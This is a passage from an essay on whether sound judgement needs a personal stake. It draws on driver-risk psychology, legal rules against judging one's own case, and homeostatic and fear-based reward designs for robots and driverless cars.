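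Damasio's conclusion is more careful than that of some of his readers. He says a pilot landing in bad weather mustn't let feelings distract him from the details, but needs feelings about the passengers, the crew and his own family to keep to his larger aim. He mentions the conductor Herbert von Karajan, who let two psychologists record his pulse as he landed his private jet. Just after touchdown, they told him to take off again at a steep angle. His pulse rose a little, but far less than when he conducted Beethoven.

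### Feeling at the wheel

Several psychologists think that feelings control ordinary driving as well as emergencies. In the 1970s, Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed what became known as zero-risk theory. As *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* explains it, driving is mostly an automatic routine of keeping safety margins, such as the time gap to the car in front. Each driver has a comfort zone in which they feel no risk. Someone who likes a two-second gap will stay about 50 metres behind the next car at 25 metres per second. If the gap shrinks to 25 metres, the driver feels uneasy and slows down until the feeling has gone.

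Ray Fuller, an Irish psychologist, at first gave feeling a smaller role. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* notes that he replaced the idea of risk with a trade-off in the driving task itself. Roughly, drivers compare what the road demands with what they can manage, and slow down when the margin between the two gets small. In his later risk allostasis theory, drivers detect that margin through a feeling of risk. The Norwegian psychologist Truls Vaa goes further with his risk monitor model, in which the whole body evolved as an instrument for detecting danger and drivers use it constantly.

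Most of these theories borrow from Damasio, according to *What You May Not See Might Slow You Down Anyway*, but they differ on when feelings play a part. In Summala's later work, drivers have an unpleasant feeling only when something breaches a safety margin. In Fuller's and Vaa's theories, drivers constantly compare how they feel with how they like to feel.

If feeling does regulate speed, its level should be about the same on every road, because drivers will slow down on the difficult ones. D. H. Taylor's 1964 paper, *Drivers' Galvanic Skin Response and the Risk of Accident*, reported something like this. Drivers' skin responses per minute stayed roughly constant across different kinds of road. Fuller and colleagues later showed people films of roads at increasing speeds. Viewers' ratings of how risky the drive felt rose almost exactly in step with their ratings of how difficult it was,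 but their estimates of the chance of a crash stayed near zero until the speeds were high. People probably don't choose a speed by working out the odds.

*What You May Not See* itself used masked images, which are hidden among other pictures so that viewers don't consciously see them, and found signs that these could slow drivers down. This is more direct evidence because the researchers controlled the pictures. In the other studies, the feeling may only accompany a decision that the brain makes in some other way.

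One reason to take that possibility seriously is the computer model in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (2020). It starts from Näätänen and Summala's definition of perceived risk: the driver's own estimate of how likely an event is, multiplied by how bad it would be. The model gives each object near the road a severity score and multiplies it by the believed probability of ending up there. With invented figures, a tree with a score of 1,000 and a probability of 1% contributes 10 points, and a hedge with a score of 100 and a probability of 5% contributes 5. The program adds these up and slows or steers to keep the total below a limit. The paper's title describes the resulting driving as human-like.

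This program has no fear of trees. It uses a number representing risk to do the job that the theories give to feeling. A defender of the stake claim can fairly point out that the researchers had to get their measurements of risk from people who did feel something, and others have trained machines directly on signals of human fear. That is a reason to study frightened drivers, but it doesn't show that the finished program needs to be frightened.

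Some feelings make people drive worse. *Angry Drivers Take Risky Decisions* adapted the gambling task to a driving scene in which players were told how risky their choices were. Recordings of their brain activity suggested that angry drivers registered the high risks, but they didn't become correspondingly careful. Angry drivers have strong feelings and as much to lose as calm ones, so any theory that feeling keeps drivers safe has to specify which feelings do so.

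### Driving where nothing can hurt you

Drivers in a simulator have nothing to fear from an oncoming lorry. If danger sharpens judgement, they should drive worse there than on the road. Psychologists have compared simulator and road driving many times, mostly to find out whether simulators are useful.

Researchers judge a simulator's validity by two standards. It has absolute validity if people produce the same figures in it as on the road, such as the same speeds. It has relative validity if a change has the same effect in both places. *Beyond Basics* gives alcohol as an example. Drivers, sober or drunk, might all behave a little differently in the simulator than on the road, but researchers can still use it to study drink if drink makes the same difference in both. The same review describes a study in which 47 drivers followed a set route on the road and in a simulator. The study gave early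 support for relative validity. Absolute validity is harder to achieve, and *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* reports limited evidence for it.

People therefore drive somewhat differently when a crash can't hurt them, but not always in the direction that the stake claim predicts. *Driving simulator validation for speed research* (Godley, Triggs and Fildes, 2002) compared speeds in a simulator and a real car. Participants generally drove faster in the real car, and they slowed for rumble strips in much the same pattern in both. Their speeds gave no sign that being safe from harm had made them reckless.

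An experiment that isolated danger would have to keep everything else the same, which is very difficult. A simulator lacks much of the motion and some of the visual detail of a real car, so a clumsy turn in one may have nothing to do with a lack of fear. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021) came fairly close to such an experiment. In a simulator and in a real car on a track, 41 drivers had a metre-wide gym ball cross the road right in front of them. The study examined how far drivers felt present in the simulated scene, and a gym ball suits that purpose, but it can hardly injure someone in a car. The real drive was therefore more realistic than the simulated one without being much more dangerous, apart from the risk in a sudden swerve.

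A defender of the stake claim can reasonably reply that the drivers in all these simulator studies learned on real roads, where mistakes could hurt them, and brought their habits with them. Someone who had only ever driven in a simulator might be much worse. That may be so, but people do not learn reliably from danger, because most dangerous driving ends without a crash. Drivers who could have been killed experience only an early arrival. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* describes how young drivers who take risks and suffer no crash or penalty may learn that the behaviour is acceptable.

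Remote drivers would make a better test, since they move real cars among real people without being in danger themselves. Little published evidence isolates the effect of that safety. Research on remote driving has mostly dealt with signal delay and with how much of a scene an operator can grasp through a screen, and either could cause mistakes that look like carelessness. With a half-second delay, a car travels 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour, and more than 13 metres at 60, before the operator's reaction can take effect. If remote drivers turned out to crash more often, we would have to account for both problems before blaming their lack of fear.

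Military drone crews run no physical risk from the people they watch or attack, yet US Air Force surveys have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in some of them. Distance clearly doesn't stop all crew members from caring about what happens to those people. The surveys weren't designed to test whether crews make better or worse decisions because they are safe.

### When protection makes drivers bolder

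The best evidence that personal danger makes people careful comes from risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that compulsory safety equipment in American cars had saved occupants' lives but hadn't reduced deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

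Peltzman worked from national statistics, which have many possible explanations. In a smaller study from Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as similar taxis without them, and observers who rode along noticed sharper driving in the taxis with the brakes. In *An experimental test of risk compensation* (Streff and Geller, 1988), people drove go-karts with or without a seat belt. Drivers who wore a belt from the start went no faster than drivers without one, but those who began without a belt and then put one on sped up more than those who had worn one throughout. People seem to respond more to a change they can feel than to the level of protection itself.

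The effect is real in some settings, but it's usually much too small to cancel the benefit to the person protected. The US road-safety regulator estimates that seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%. Suppose belts made drivers so much bolder that they crashed 10% more often. A belted driver's risk would still fall by about 40%, to 0.55 × 1.1 = 0.605 of what it was before. Pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, would face 1.1 times their old risk.

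The pedestrian's position helps the claim that a driver needs something at stake to judge soundly. A driver's fear for his own safety also protects other people, and when he feels safer they may lose some of that protection. Economists usually credit Gordon Tullock with the suggestion that a sharp spike in the middle of the steering wheel would make everyone drive carefully, and few people doubt that it would slow traffic.

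However, a spike wouldn't help a driver understand a rolling road block. The driver would approach more slowly and have more time to think, but would still have to work out what the police were doing. Risk compensation is evidence about how much risk people accept, while most of the strange failures of driverless cars concern how the car interprets the scene. A car's protection of pedestrians also doesn't have to depend on protecting itself. If its designers set a penalty of 10,000 points for hitting a pedestrian, that penalty stays the same when they fit a stronger bumper.

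### Judging one's own case

People often give sensible advice about a friend's marriage but handle their own badly. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) named this pattern after King Solomon, who was famous for his wisdom towards others but managed his own life poorly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, they asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had been unfaithful. Participants described how the situation might develop and answered questions about it. The researchers scored the answers for wise reasoning, which included recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise and considering other people's points of view.

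Participants reasoned more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. In further experiments, this gap disappeared among those who thought about their own problem as though it were happening to someone else. Older people showed the same pattern as younger ones, so a long life with plenty at stake hadn't removed the gap.

The participants were responding to imagined betrayals, and nobody checked whether the wiser reasoners would have behaved any better. The experiments also compared concern for oneself with concern for a friend, not with indifference. The participants who reasoned best probably cared about the outcome even though it wouldn't happen to them, like the lorry driver who brakes for a cat. This fits the view that judgement needs caring, but not the premise that people must be personally at risk to care.

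The same problem occurs in driving. A driver who has just knocked down a cyclist has a strong personal interest in leaving before the police arrive, and some drivers do. They can see that the cyclist needs help, but their own stake has become the main obstacle to staying and helping.

The law has long assumed that a personal stake can distort judgement, which is why nobody may be a judge in their own case. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court considered a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received his costs only if he convicted them. He made $12 from convicting Tumey. The court overturned the conviction because the arrangement would have tempted an average person in the mayor's position, so it did not have to decide whether the $12 had swayed him.

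An interest other than money can also disqualify a judge. In 1998, Britain's highest court ruled that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet could not claim immunity from arrest. It then emerged that one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case against Pinochet. Nobody accused Hoffmann of actual bias, but the court set its own decision aside. Seven judges reheard the appeal the following year and also allowed the extradition case to go ahead, though on far fewer charges. The rule that disqualified Hoffmann requires judges to have no cause of their own in the result. They can still care about other things, and a judge with no concern for justice would be a disaster.

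## Machines given something to lose

The evidence from people is hard to interpret because nobody can remove a driver's personal stake without changing the rest of the driver. Engineers can make a cleaner comparison with machines by building one robot that needs something and another that doesn't, then testing whether the need helps the robot cope better with surprises.

It is easy to give a machine a need but difficult to connect that need to what the machine learns about the rest of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner already restores homeostasis when it returns to its charger on a low battery, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out, but nobody would expect it to handle a rolling road block.

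### Reward as the relief of a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers choose the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body instead. Their theory is about animals, but engineers can use the same mathematics. It starts with the quantities that an animal has to regulate, such as glucose and temperature, and gives each a set point, its ideal value. The animal's "drive" is its overall distance from the set points:

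D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity and h₁* is its set point, and likewise for the others. The constants n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for any event is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and a robot's battery holds 7 units of charge, with a set point of 10. With only one quantity to regulate, the drive is the square of the shortfall, which is 9. Adding a unit of charge cuts the shortfall to 2 and the drive to 4, so it earns a reward of 5. The next unit earns 3, and the one after that earns 1. A fourth would take the battery past its set point and earn −1. A unit of charge therefore earns more when the battery is lower, without anyone having to adjust the reward.

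The value of meeting one need also depends on the others. If the motor is 3 degrees too hot when the battery is one unit short, the drive is √(1⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.06. Filling the battery lowers it only to 9, so the last unit of charge is worth about 0.06 instead of 1, and the robot does better to cool its motor. This partly answers the relevance problem, because the robot's priorities change with its condition without anyone having to write a rule for each case. But the formula can only rank events by their effect on the quantities that somebody put into it.

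Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that collecting reward and staying near the set points are the same aim, provided later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The robot could take either of two routes from a shortfall of 3 to a full battery. On a gentle route, the shortfall goes 3, 2, 1, 0, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. On a reckless route, it goes 3, 10, 5, 0, and the rewards are −91, 75 and 25. Both sets of rewards add up to 9, because the robot regains the reward it lost when its drive rose. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the total is 8.51 for the gentle route and −3.25 for the reckless one.

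The theory also explains why an animal might act before anything has gone wrong. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated animal that could either warm itself or do nothing learned to warm itself at the signal. A car that braked before a bend to protect its bodywork would be doing something similar.

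The formula also makes the robot cautious. Suppose the robot has a full battery and must either lose 1 unit for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 10. Both options lose 1 unit on average, but the average drive is 1 after the certain loss and 10 after the gamble. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to prefer the safer of two options with equal average payoffs.

An animal can't learn that death is bad by dying, so a simulation tested whether an agent could learn to avoid extremes without visiting them. The agent started 30 units from its set point, knowing nothing, and moved one unit at a time. Long runs in the wrong direction were unlikely, and each wrong step made the agent less inclined to repeat it. After a million steps, it had never been more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the furthest any got was 61 units. This works because the danger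 grows gradually. In driving, a single decision can take someone from comfortable to dead, and an agent that learned only from its own experience would get no smaller harm as a warning first.

Having a need doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the right thing either. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use a food's taste and smell to estimate how much it will help them. That would explain why animals work for saccharin, which contains no calories. A machine with a need could be fooled too, much as Spivak's imaginary computer could satisfy its objective with a recording of a heartbeat.

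The simulated agents have only a represented cost, because their "temperature" is a number and nothing overheats if it rises. A physical robot that used the formula to protect its real battery would have homeostasis, but the formula would still be a cost function. An engineer could add the squared shortfall to the toy planner's score and get the same choices. The mathematics contributes a way to calculate many penalties from a few needs.

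### Machines that depend on their own decisions

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals never ask whose goals they are. They propose that a machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, and that homeostasis could provide that goal. They suggest building the machine's body with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid metal. They predict that such machines would have equivalents of feelings and work better across a range of environments.

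The idea has a precedent in the homeostat, an electrical device that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the mid-20th century. It could restore its own stability after a disturbance. But like Watt's governor, it didn't use this ability to learn about anything else.

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a low battery or a damaged sensor could give a machine a stake only if that condition is part of the system that controls the machine, not just described in text. If a user tells a chatbot that its battery is at 3%, the chatbot may write anxiously about it, but the way it works doesn't change.

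Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a small version of the proposal in software. They used a neural network that learned to recognise images of either handwritten digits or items of clothing. The learning rate of such a network controls how much each example changes it. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up when the world changes, and if it is too high, the network keeps overwriting what it has learned. Programmers usually fix the rate or adjust it with a standard routine, but in this experiment it depended on the images the network was learning to recognise. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it.

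At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program decided whether to accept the effect of the current digit. If the rate was at its starting value of 0.005 and the program read the digit as a 7, accepting the effect would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program simulated learning from its recent images at both the old rate and the new one, and compared how accurately it would then classify them. It accepted the effect only if the new rate gave higher accuracy.

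Man and colleagues made the network's task harder by repeatedly choosing two kinds of image and swapping their labels, so that pictures of a zero might then count as nines. In the harshest condition they did this 500 times in each pass through the data, or once every 100 images. They ran each version 20 times.

With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse, and stayed close up to about ten swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, was very erratic. The self-regulating network also did best on average when calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, although it tended to keep its learning rate high after the swaps had subsided.

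The self-regulating network adapted better, but this may not be because it was vulnerable. It tested a change of learning rate on recent data before adopting it, which is sensible for any program. A program that didn't depend on the digits could test both a higher and a lower rate every time, and might well adapt faster because it wouldn't have to wait for a useful digit. Man and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and they say they also didn't compare their network with ADAM, a standard method that adapts the size of a network's learning steps.

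The pseudocode Man and colleagues published weakens the case further. It changes the learning rate according to the program's own label for the digit, even if the label is wrong. If the program reads a 3 as an 8, its rate goes up, just as it predicted, whereas an animal that mistakes poison for food is still poisoned. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that the network was never shown an unfamiliar kind of image, so the experiment tested how it handles familiar things whose meaning changes, rather than new things like those a car might meet on the road.

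This network has a weak form of homeostasis, because it works badly if its learning rate leaves a certain range. But the network isn't precarious, since it still exists when its learning rate is useless, and a programmer can reset it.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, calling an agent mortal only if it can enter a state in which it can no longer act and from which nobody resets it. An ordinary simulated car isn't mortal, because the program puts it back at the start after each crash. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that damage to its sensors, moving parts or decision-making makes a permanent inability to act more likely.

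They expect a mortal agent to seek "empowerment", roughly the range of future situations its actions can bring about. A wrecked agent has none, so a mortal agent should be wary of anything it can't undo, as a person might be more careful about breaking a glass jar than about taking off the lid. This caution could be useful in an unfamiliar situation, because the agent could keep its options open without knowing exactly what might go wrong. For example, waiting behind an oddly behaving patrol car keeps more options open than squeezing past it.

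Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiment of their own. In one result they cite, an agent that used its internal states to switch between strategies did better than standard designs, especially in complex surroundings. It also beat a version that could use everything it observed to choose a strategy. This suggests that organising a machine around its needs can help it learn. But engineers can do this without making the machine mortal, and they can also penalise irreversible actions directly. Showing that mortality matters would require comparing a mortal agent with one that had the same information and penalties but could always start again.

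### A car that monitors its own damage

Schmalzried applies homeostasis to driving. In his design, sensors monitor the car's own bodywork, wheels, engine and battery. When everything is in order, the car is in its baseline state, which has the value 1, and damage lowers that value. The designers decide how much each part matters, and they rank the bodywork and wheels first because collisions damage them.

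The software uses the usual cameras, radar and lidar mainly to forecast damage to the car, rather than to name objects. A place that the car can enter safely scores 1, and an extremely dangerous one scores 0.01. Another vehicle might score 0.3, meaning that a collision with it would reduce the car's state to about 0.3.

The software arranges these scores in circles around the car, half a metre apart, with separate circles for the road surface, the height of the car and the space above it. There are 90 to 120 circles, each with about 14,400 points. Together they form a map of risk, and the car steers towards the high scores. The software updates the map every 50 milliseconds, using the last second of sensor data. If a danger is approaching quickly, its score falls before it arrives. The car relies heavily on this early drop, because the map combines everything more than 10 metres away, and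 a car at 60 miles per hour covers 10 metres in less than 0.4 seconds.

Dangers also stay on the map for a while after the sensors lose them, in case a pedestrian who has walked away turns back. If another vehicle briefly hid an officer who was signalling the car to stop, the map would keep the risk of hitting something there but not the instruction to stop.

The car would learn the scores by crashing in simulation as often as possible. The software would predict the damage before each crash, then compare its prediction with the simulated result. If it gave a wall 0.6 and the crash left the car at 0.4, it would lower its score for walls like that at that speed. Human reviewers could also correct the maps.

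A car whose only aim was to avoid damage would stay in the garage. Schmalzried therefore makes the battery seem emptier than it is whenever someone enters a destination. For a trip that needs 30% of the charge, the software subtracts slightly more than 30%, and the car gets credits for recharging when it arrives. Protecting the bodywork must always take priority over keeping the battery charged, or a car low on charge might ram an obstacle to reach a charger sooner.

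The paper ends with a short sketch of code in which a cow approaches the car. There are no test results, so we can only ask how the design ought to handle the cases raised so far.

The software ought to learn easily how to treat plastic bags and rocks, because only the rocks do damage. If the simulation also modeled how deep water floods engines and ruins batteries, the software would learn to give a flooded lane a low score, which would favor stopping over slowing down.

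The ball in the road is a harder case. In one of Schmalzried's own examples, a football bounces off the bodywork without harming it, and the car learns to ignore footballs or give them very little weight. A good driver slows down because a child may be following the ball. The car could learn this too if a child often followed the ball in its simulations, but then it would be learning from what the designers put in the simulations, not from damage to itself.

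The design seems to make the wrong choice at a rolling road block. The patrol car is solid and scores badly, while the empty shoulder scores close to 1. Passing on the shoulder does the driverless car no harm, so monitoring its own damage gives it no reason to stay behind the patrol car.

Schmalzried partly anticipates this problem. A stopped car and a fallen tree can look equally risky on the map, although a driver should wait behind the car and turn round at the tree. He therefore adds a second layer, an internal language in which the software attaches instructions such as "stop and wait" to what it detects. At a road block, the right response would depend mostly on that layer, which needs an understanding of other road users that doesn't come from protecting the bodywork.

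The car nominally has homeostasis, since it would try to keep its real parts in working order, but it still wouldn't be precarious. Ordinary penalties for damage would probably work as well for avoiding walls, rocks and water. Simulated crashes could set those penalties automatically, which is the practical attraction. Engineers could also use the same crashes to set the weights in an ordinary cost function.

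### The pedestrian problem

A pedestrian is much softer than a wall, so a car programmed only to limit damage to itself would hit the pedestrian rather than the wall. Schmalzried's solution is to program the simulation so that hitting a person counts as near-total damage to the car.

Suppose that hitting a wall would leave the car at 0.40 and hitting a pedestrian would leave it at 0.90, with a dented bonnet. The car can steer into the wall or stay in its lane, where it will certainly hit the pedestrian. Alternatively, it may have a lane in which the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 50%. If the software averages the possible outcomes by their probability, the scores are as follows, and the highest wins:

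| Action | Real damage only | Pedestrian counted as 0.01 | Pedestrian counted as −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the wall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Certainly hit the pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.01 | −100 |
| 50% chance of hitting the pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.505 | −49.5 |

If only real damage counts, the car never chooses the wall. Counting the pedestrian as 0.01 makes it choose the wall when it would otherwise be certain to hit the pedestrian, as Schmalzried intends. But it still prefers a 50% chance of running someone over to hitting the wall. This is because a car can't lose more than the whole of itself, so if designers express a person's death as damage to the car, the person can never count for more than one car. To get the right choice in the last row, they have to use a number such as −100, which doesn't correspond to any possible damage and is just an ordinary penalty, like the 10,000 points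 for a collision in the toy cost function.

The artificial value also conflicts with how the car is supposed to learn. The software improves its scores by comparing the damage it predicted with the damage its sensors report. If the car knocked someone down on a real street, the inward sensors would report only a dent, which would be evidence that hitting a person does the car about as little damage as hitting a football. Schmalzried wants human reviewers to check such experiences before other cars learn from them. The reviewers would have to prevent the car from learning how little such a collision damages it.

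Once people count as the greatest danger on the road, the car has a reason to avoid them altogether. Schmalzried recognises that this would defeat the purpose of a taxi, so he adds two corrections. Below a certain speed, people no longer count as threats. The car also earns credits, which improve its state, for carrying a passenger safely to a destination.

If a busy street carries a 2% chance of hitting someone, and the pedestrian is counted as 0.01, driving down it scores 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9802. Staying parked scores 1, so the car stays parked. A credit of 0.05 for the trip raises the score for driving to 1.0302, and the car sets off. With that credit, it would accept a risk of up to about 5% of running someone over. With a credit of 0.001, the limit would be about 0.1%. By setting the credit, the designers are deciding how much danger to pedestrians a taxi ride is worth, and they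 can't work that out from the car's body.

A sensible speed threshold also has to come from what designers know about human injuries. A car's bodywork doesn't become safer for people at any particular speed, and even a slow car can crush a small child. When there are passengers on board, Schmalzried would adjust the map again, using data from crash-test dummies, so that the car would let a rock smash its windscreen rather than swerve violently to avoid it. Damage to the car then matters less than almost anything else in the calculation.

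A machine with needs of its own may not develop concern for others by itself. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes simulations that tested something close to this. Each agent had an internal state to regulate and a partner with a state of its own. Agents learned to help their partners when the experimenters linked the two states, so that a partner's shortage also disturbed the agent's own balance, but not when they could only observe how their partners were doing. With this link, agents also learned to help as they became better at reading a partner's condition from its outward expressions.

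In the drive formula, the link adds a fraction of the partner's drive to the agent's own. If the partner's drive is 9 and the fraction is a half, the agent's drive rises by 4.5, and helping the partner becomes rewarding because it reduces that added drive. Engineers could link a robotaxi to pedestrians in a similar way, but they would have to decide whose condition counts and how much. Schmalzried makes the same kind of choice with his artificial damage, though the linked car would at least respond to how badly someone was hurt.

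Christov-Moore and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that depend on one another. Agents can often achieve more by cooperating than they could alone, so a far-sighted agent has a reason to keep its partners in good condition. In one simulation they cite, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a "pet" could move about more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. It did this once it represented the pet's states as part of its own situation. On the road, the argument from mutual dependence is weakest for the people who most need protection, such as a stranger who steps off the kerb. A robotaxi will probably never meet that person again, so it has almost nothing to gain from their future cooperation.

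### Fear as an early warning

Other researchers have borrowed warning signals from creatures that can be harmed, without trying to make the machine vulnerable. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used the pulse of human drivers. When people are frightened or tense, the body sends less blood to the skin, which a finger sensor can detect as a smaller pulse wave. In one recording, the wave begins to shrink before the driver hits a wall, so it could warn a learning program earlier than a penalty for the crash would.

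Four licensed drivers, two men and two women aged 31 to 37, each drove a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes. All four reported at least a little stress. McDuff and Kapoor recorded about 100,000 video frames along with the drivers' pulses and trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave from a frame alone. On frames not used in training, the network's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, much lower than that of random guesses. The network predicted the most stress in places such as tight turns close to a wall.

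They then used the network's output as part of the reward for a program learning to drive:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

A large pulse wave counts as calm, and λ is the weight given to the task. Suppose λ is 0.25 and driving fast beside a wall earns 0.8 for speed and 0.3 for calm, while driving slowly there earns 0.4 and 0.7. The fast option scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425 and the slow one scores 0.625, so the program learns to slow down near walls. In the open, where both speeds might earn 0.9 for calm, driving fast scores higher.

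The program had three separate tasks: keeping up its speed, getting as far as possible from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the attempt and carried a 10-point penalty. Over ten training runs for each setting, the program learned all three tasks faster with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with either alone. A program given only the calm reward stayed safe by hardly moving, as one would expect when nothing else was rewarded.

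McDuff and Kapoor wondered whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced its output with a reward calculated from the exact distance, and the program did worse on the speed task. They think the drivers' reactions also reflected other things, such as the danger of turning too fast. So in this test, a simple hand-written reward didn't work as well as a signal learned from people. One that included speed and the sharpness of the turn might have worked as well, but they didn't try it.

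The program's loss was only represented, even though the signals behind it came from human bodies. The drivers weren't in danger either, because they were using a simulator. Their stress was presumably habitual from real driving or a reaction to the game, but it still contained useful information about which situations were likely to end in a crash. Most of the reported results used signals from only one of the four drivers, though signals from the other three produced similar results.

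In a further experiment, McDuff and Kapoor reduced the calm reward's share of the total with each attempt, from all of it at the start to less than 2% by the 95th. This program went longer between collisions than one that kept the best fixed mixture. Something like fear apparently helped it learn and then became almost unnecessary. That fits the idea that concern for oneself helps good judgement develop, but counts against the idea that a good driver has to keep feeling it. However, the maze contained no other road users, so avoiding its walls required skill more than judgement.

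A program can also learn its warning signal from its own disasters. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton and his colleagues proposed a method they called "intrinsic fear". They had noticed that programs trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learn to avoid a catastrophe and later repeat it. As a program improves, its recent experience contains fewer disasters, and further training can erase what it learned from the old ones.

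Their remedy was a second network that learns to recognise situations shortly before a catastrophe. Its estimate of the danger is multiplied by a weight the designers set, then subtracted from the value of any action that leads to such a situation. With an estimated 30% chance of an imminent crash and a weight of 10, the action loses 3 points. The method improved results on simple test problems and some Atari video games. The programs it improved on already received ordinary rewards and penalties, so the early warning added something. But the warning is itself a penalty, and it doesn't give the program anything more to lose.

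Xiangkun He and colleagues later brought a similar idea to driving. They modelled their method on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to threats, and trained the software to anticipate dangerous outcomes and keep its estimate of danger low. In tests in hazardous traffic, it committed fewer safety violations than other learning methods and did about as well as 30 licensed human drivers. Here too the "fear" is a penalty represented in the software. It works better than a plain penalty for crashing because it comes earlier and also covers near misses.

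These warnings depend on which outcomes the software has been trained to treat as disasters. A Waymo that passes a rolling road block on an empty shoulder may not come close to hitting anything. A network trained to recognise the moments before a crash would have no basis for a warning, unless its designers had also trained it to treat driving into the space the police were clearing as dangerous.

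## Acting as if a machine had common sense

Many engineers aim directly at sensible driving without copying anything from living things, not even fear as a warning signal. They want as-if common sense, which means that the car behaves as a sensible person would, whatever produces the behavior.

The definition leaves open how closely the car's behavior must match a sensible person's. The easiest standard to meet is driving like a sensible person in ordinary traffic. A harder one is doing so in situations that neither the car's designers nor its training covered, as Hogan did at his first rolling road block. Acting for the right reasons is harder still. A car might hang back because the police are holding up traffic or because the shoulder happens to be too narrow for passing, and only the first is a good reason.

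Critics of as-if common sense mostly doubt that a machine can keep matching people in new situations unless it also has the right reasons.

### Copying without understanding

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so the test covers new cases as well as familiar ones. Turing guessed that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

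A driving test usually takes less than an hour. We let strangers drive alone after such a short test because we assume they already have common sense. Someone who has lived among people for 17 years presumably knows that children chase balls. An examiner can't assume this about a machine, so the machine has to demonstrate far more.

Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". One of his examples was the lift. Human operators once followed rules about when to stop and how much weight to carry. Engineers later built those rules into the controls, and a modern lift does the operator's job without understanding any of it. Dennett thought that human comprehension was made up of many such competences. If he was right, we can't dismiss a machine's as-if common sense just because the machine's parts understand nothing, since the parts of a brain understand nothing either.

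However, a street is much less predictable than a lift shaft. Dennett also liked to retell the story of a digger wasp whose routine looks thoughtful until somebody interferes with it. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, sometimes dozens of times. Some wasps gave up after two or three rounds, which most retellings leave out.

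Driving software could have a similar hidden flaw. Suppose that everyone who directs traffic in a car's training recordings wears a bright jacket. The network might learn to obey anyone in a bright jacket instead of anyone directing traffic. Its driving would be the same in every recording either way, and the difference would appear only when a nurse in jeans waved cars round a crash.

Test mileage is a poor way to find such flaws. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how little it can prove. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They put the human rate at about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. If a car with that rate drives for a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, the chance that it has no fatal crash at all is

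(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, its record would look the same as that of a car that never crashes. It would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver, and the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that designers need rules whose safety they can prove.

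### Rules with exceptions

McCarthy's approach in 1959 was to write down what sensible people know and let a program draw the conclusions. For driving, traffic law is the obvious place to start, but it isn't enough, as Goodall (2014) explains in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. If a fallen branch blocks a lane beside a double yellow line and nothing is coming the other way, a reasonable person drives round it, but a car that follows the law literally waits until somebody clears the branch. Lawmakers could add an exception, but the car would then need workable definitions of "obstruction" and "safe", and would have to apply them without ever being completely certain of what it detects.

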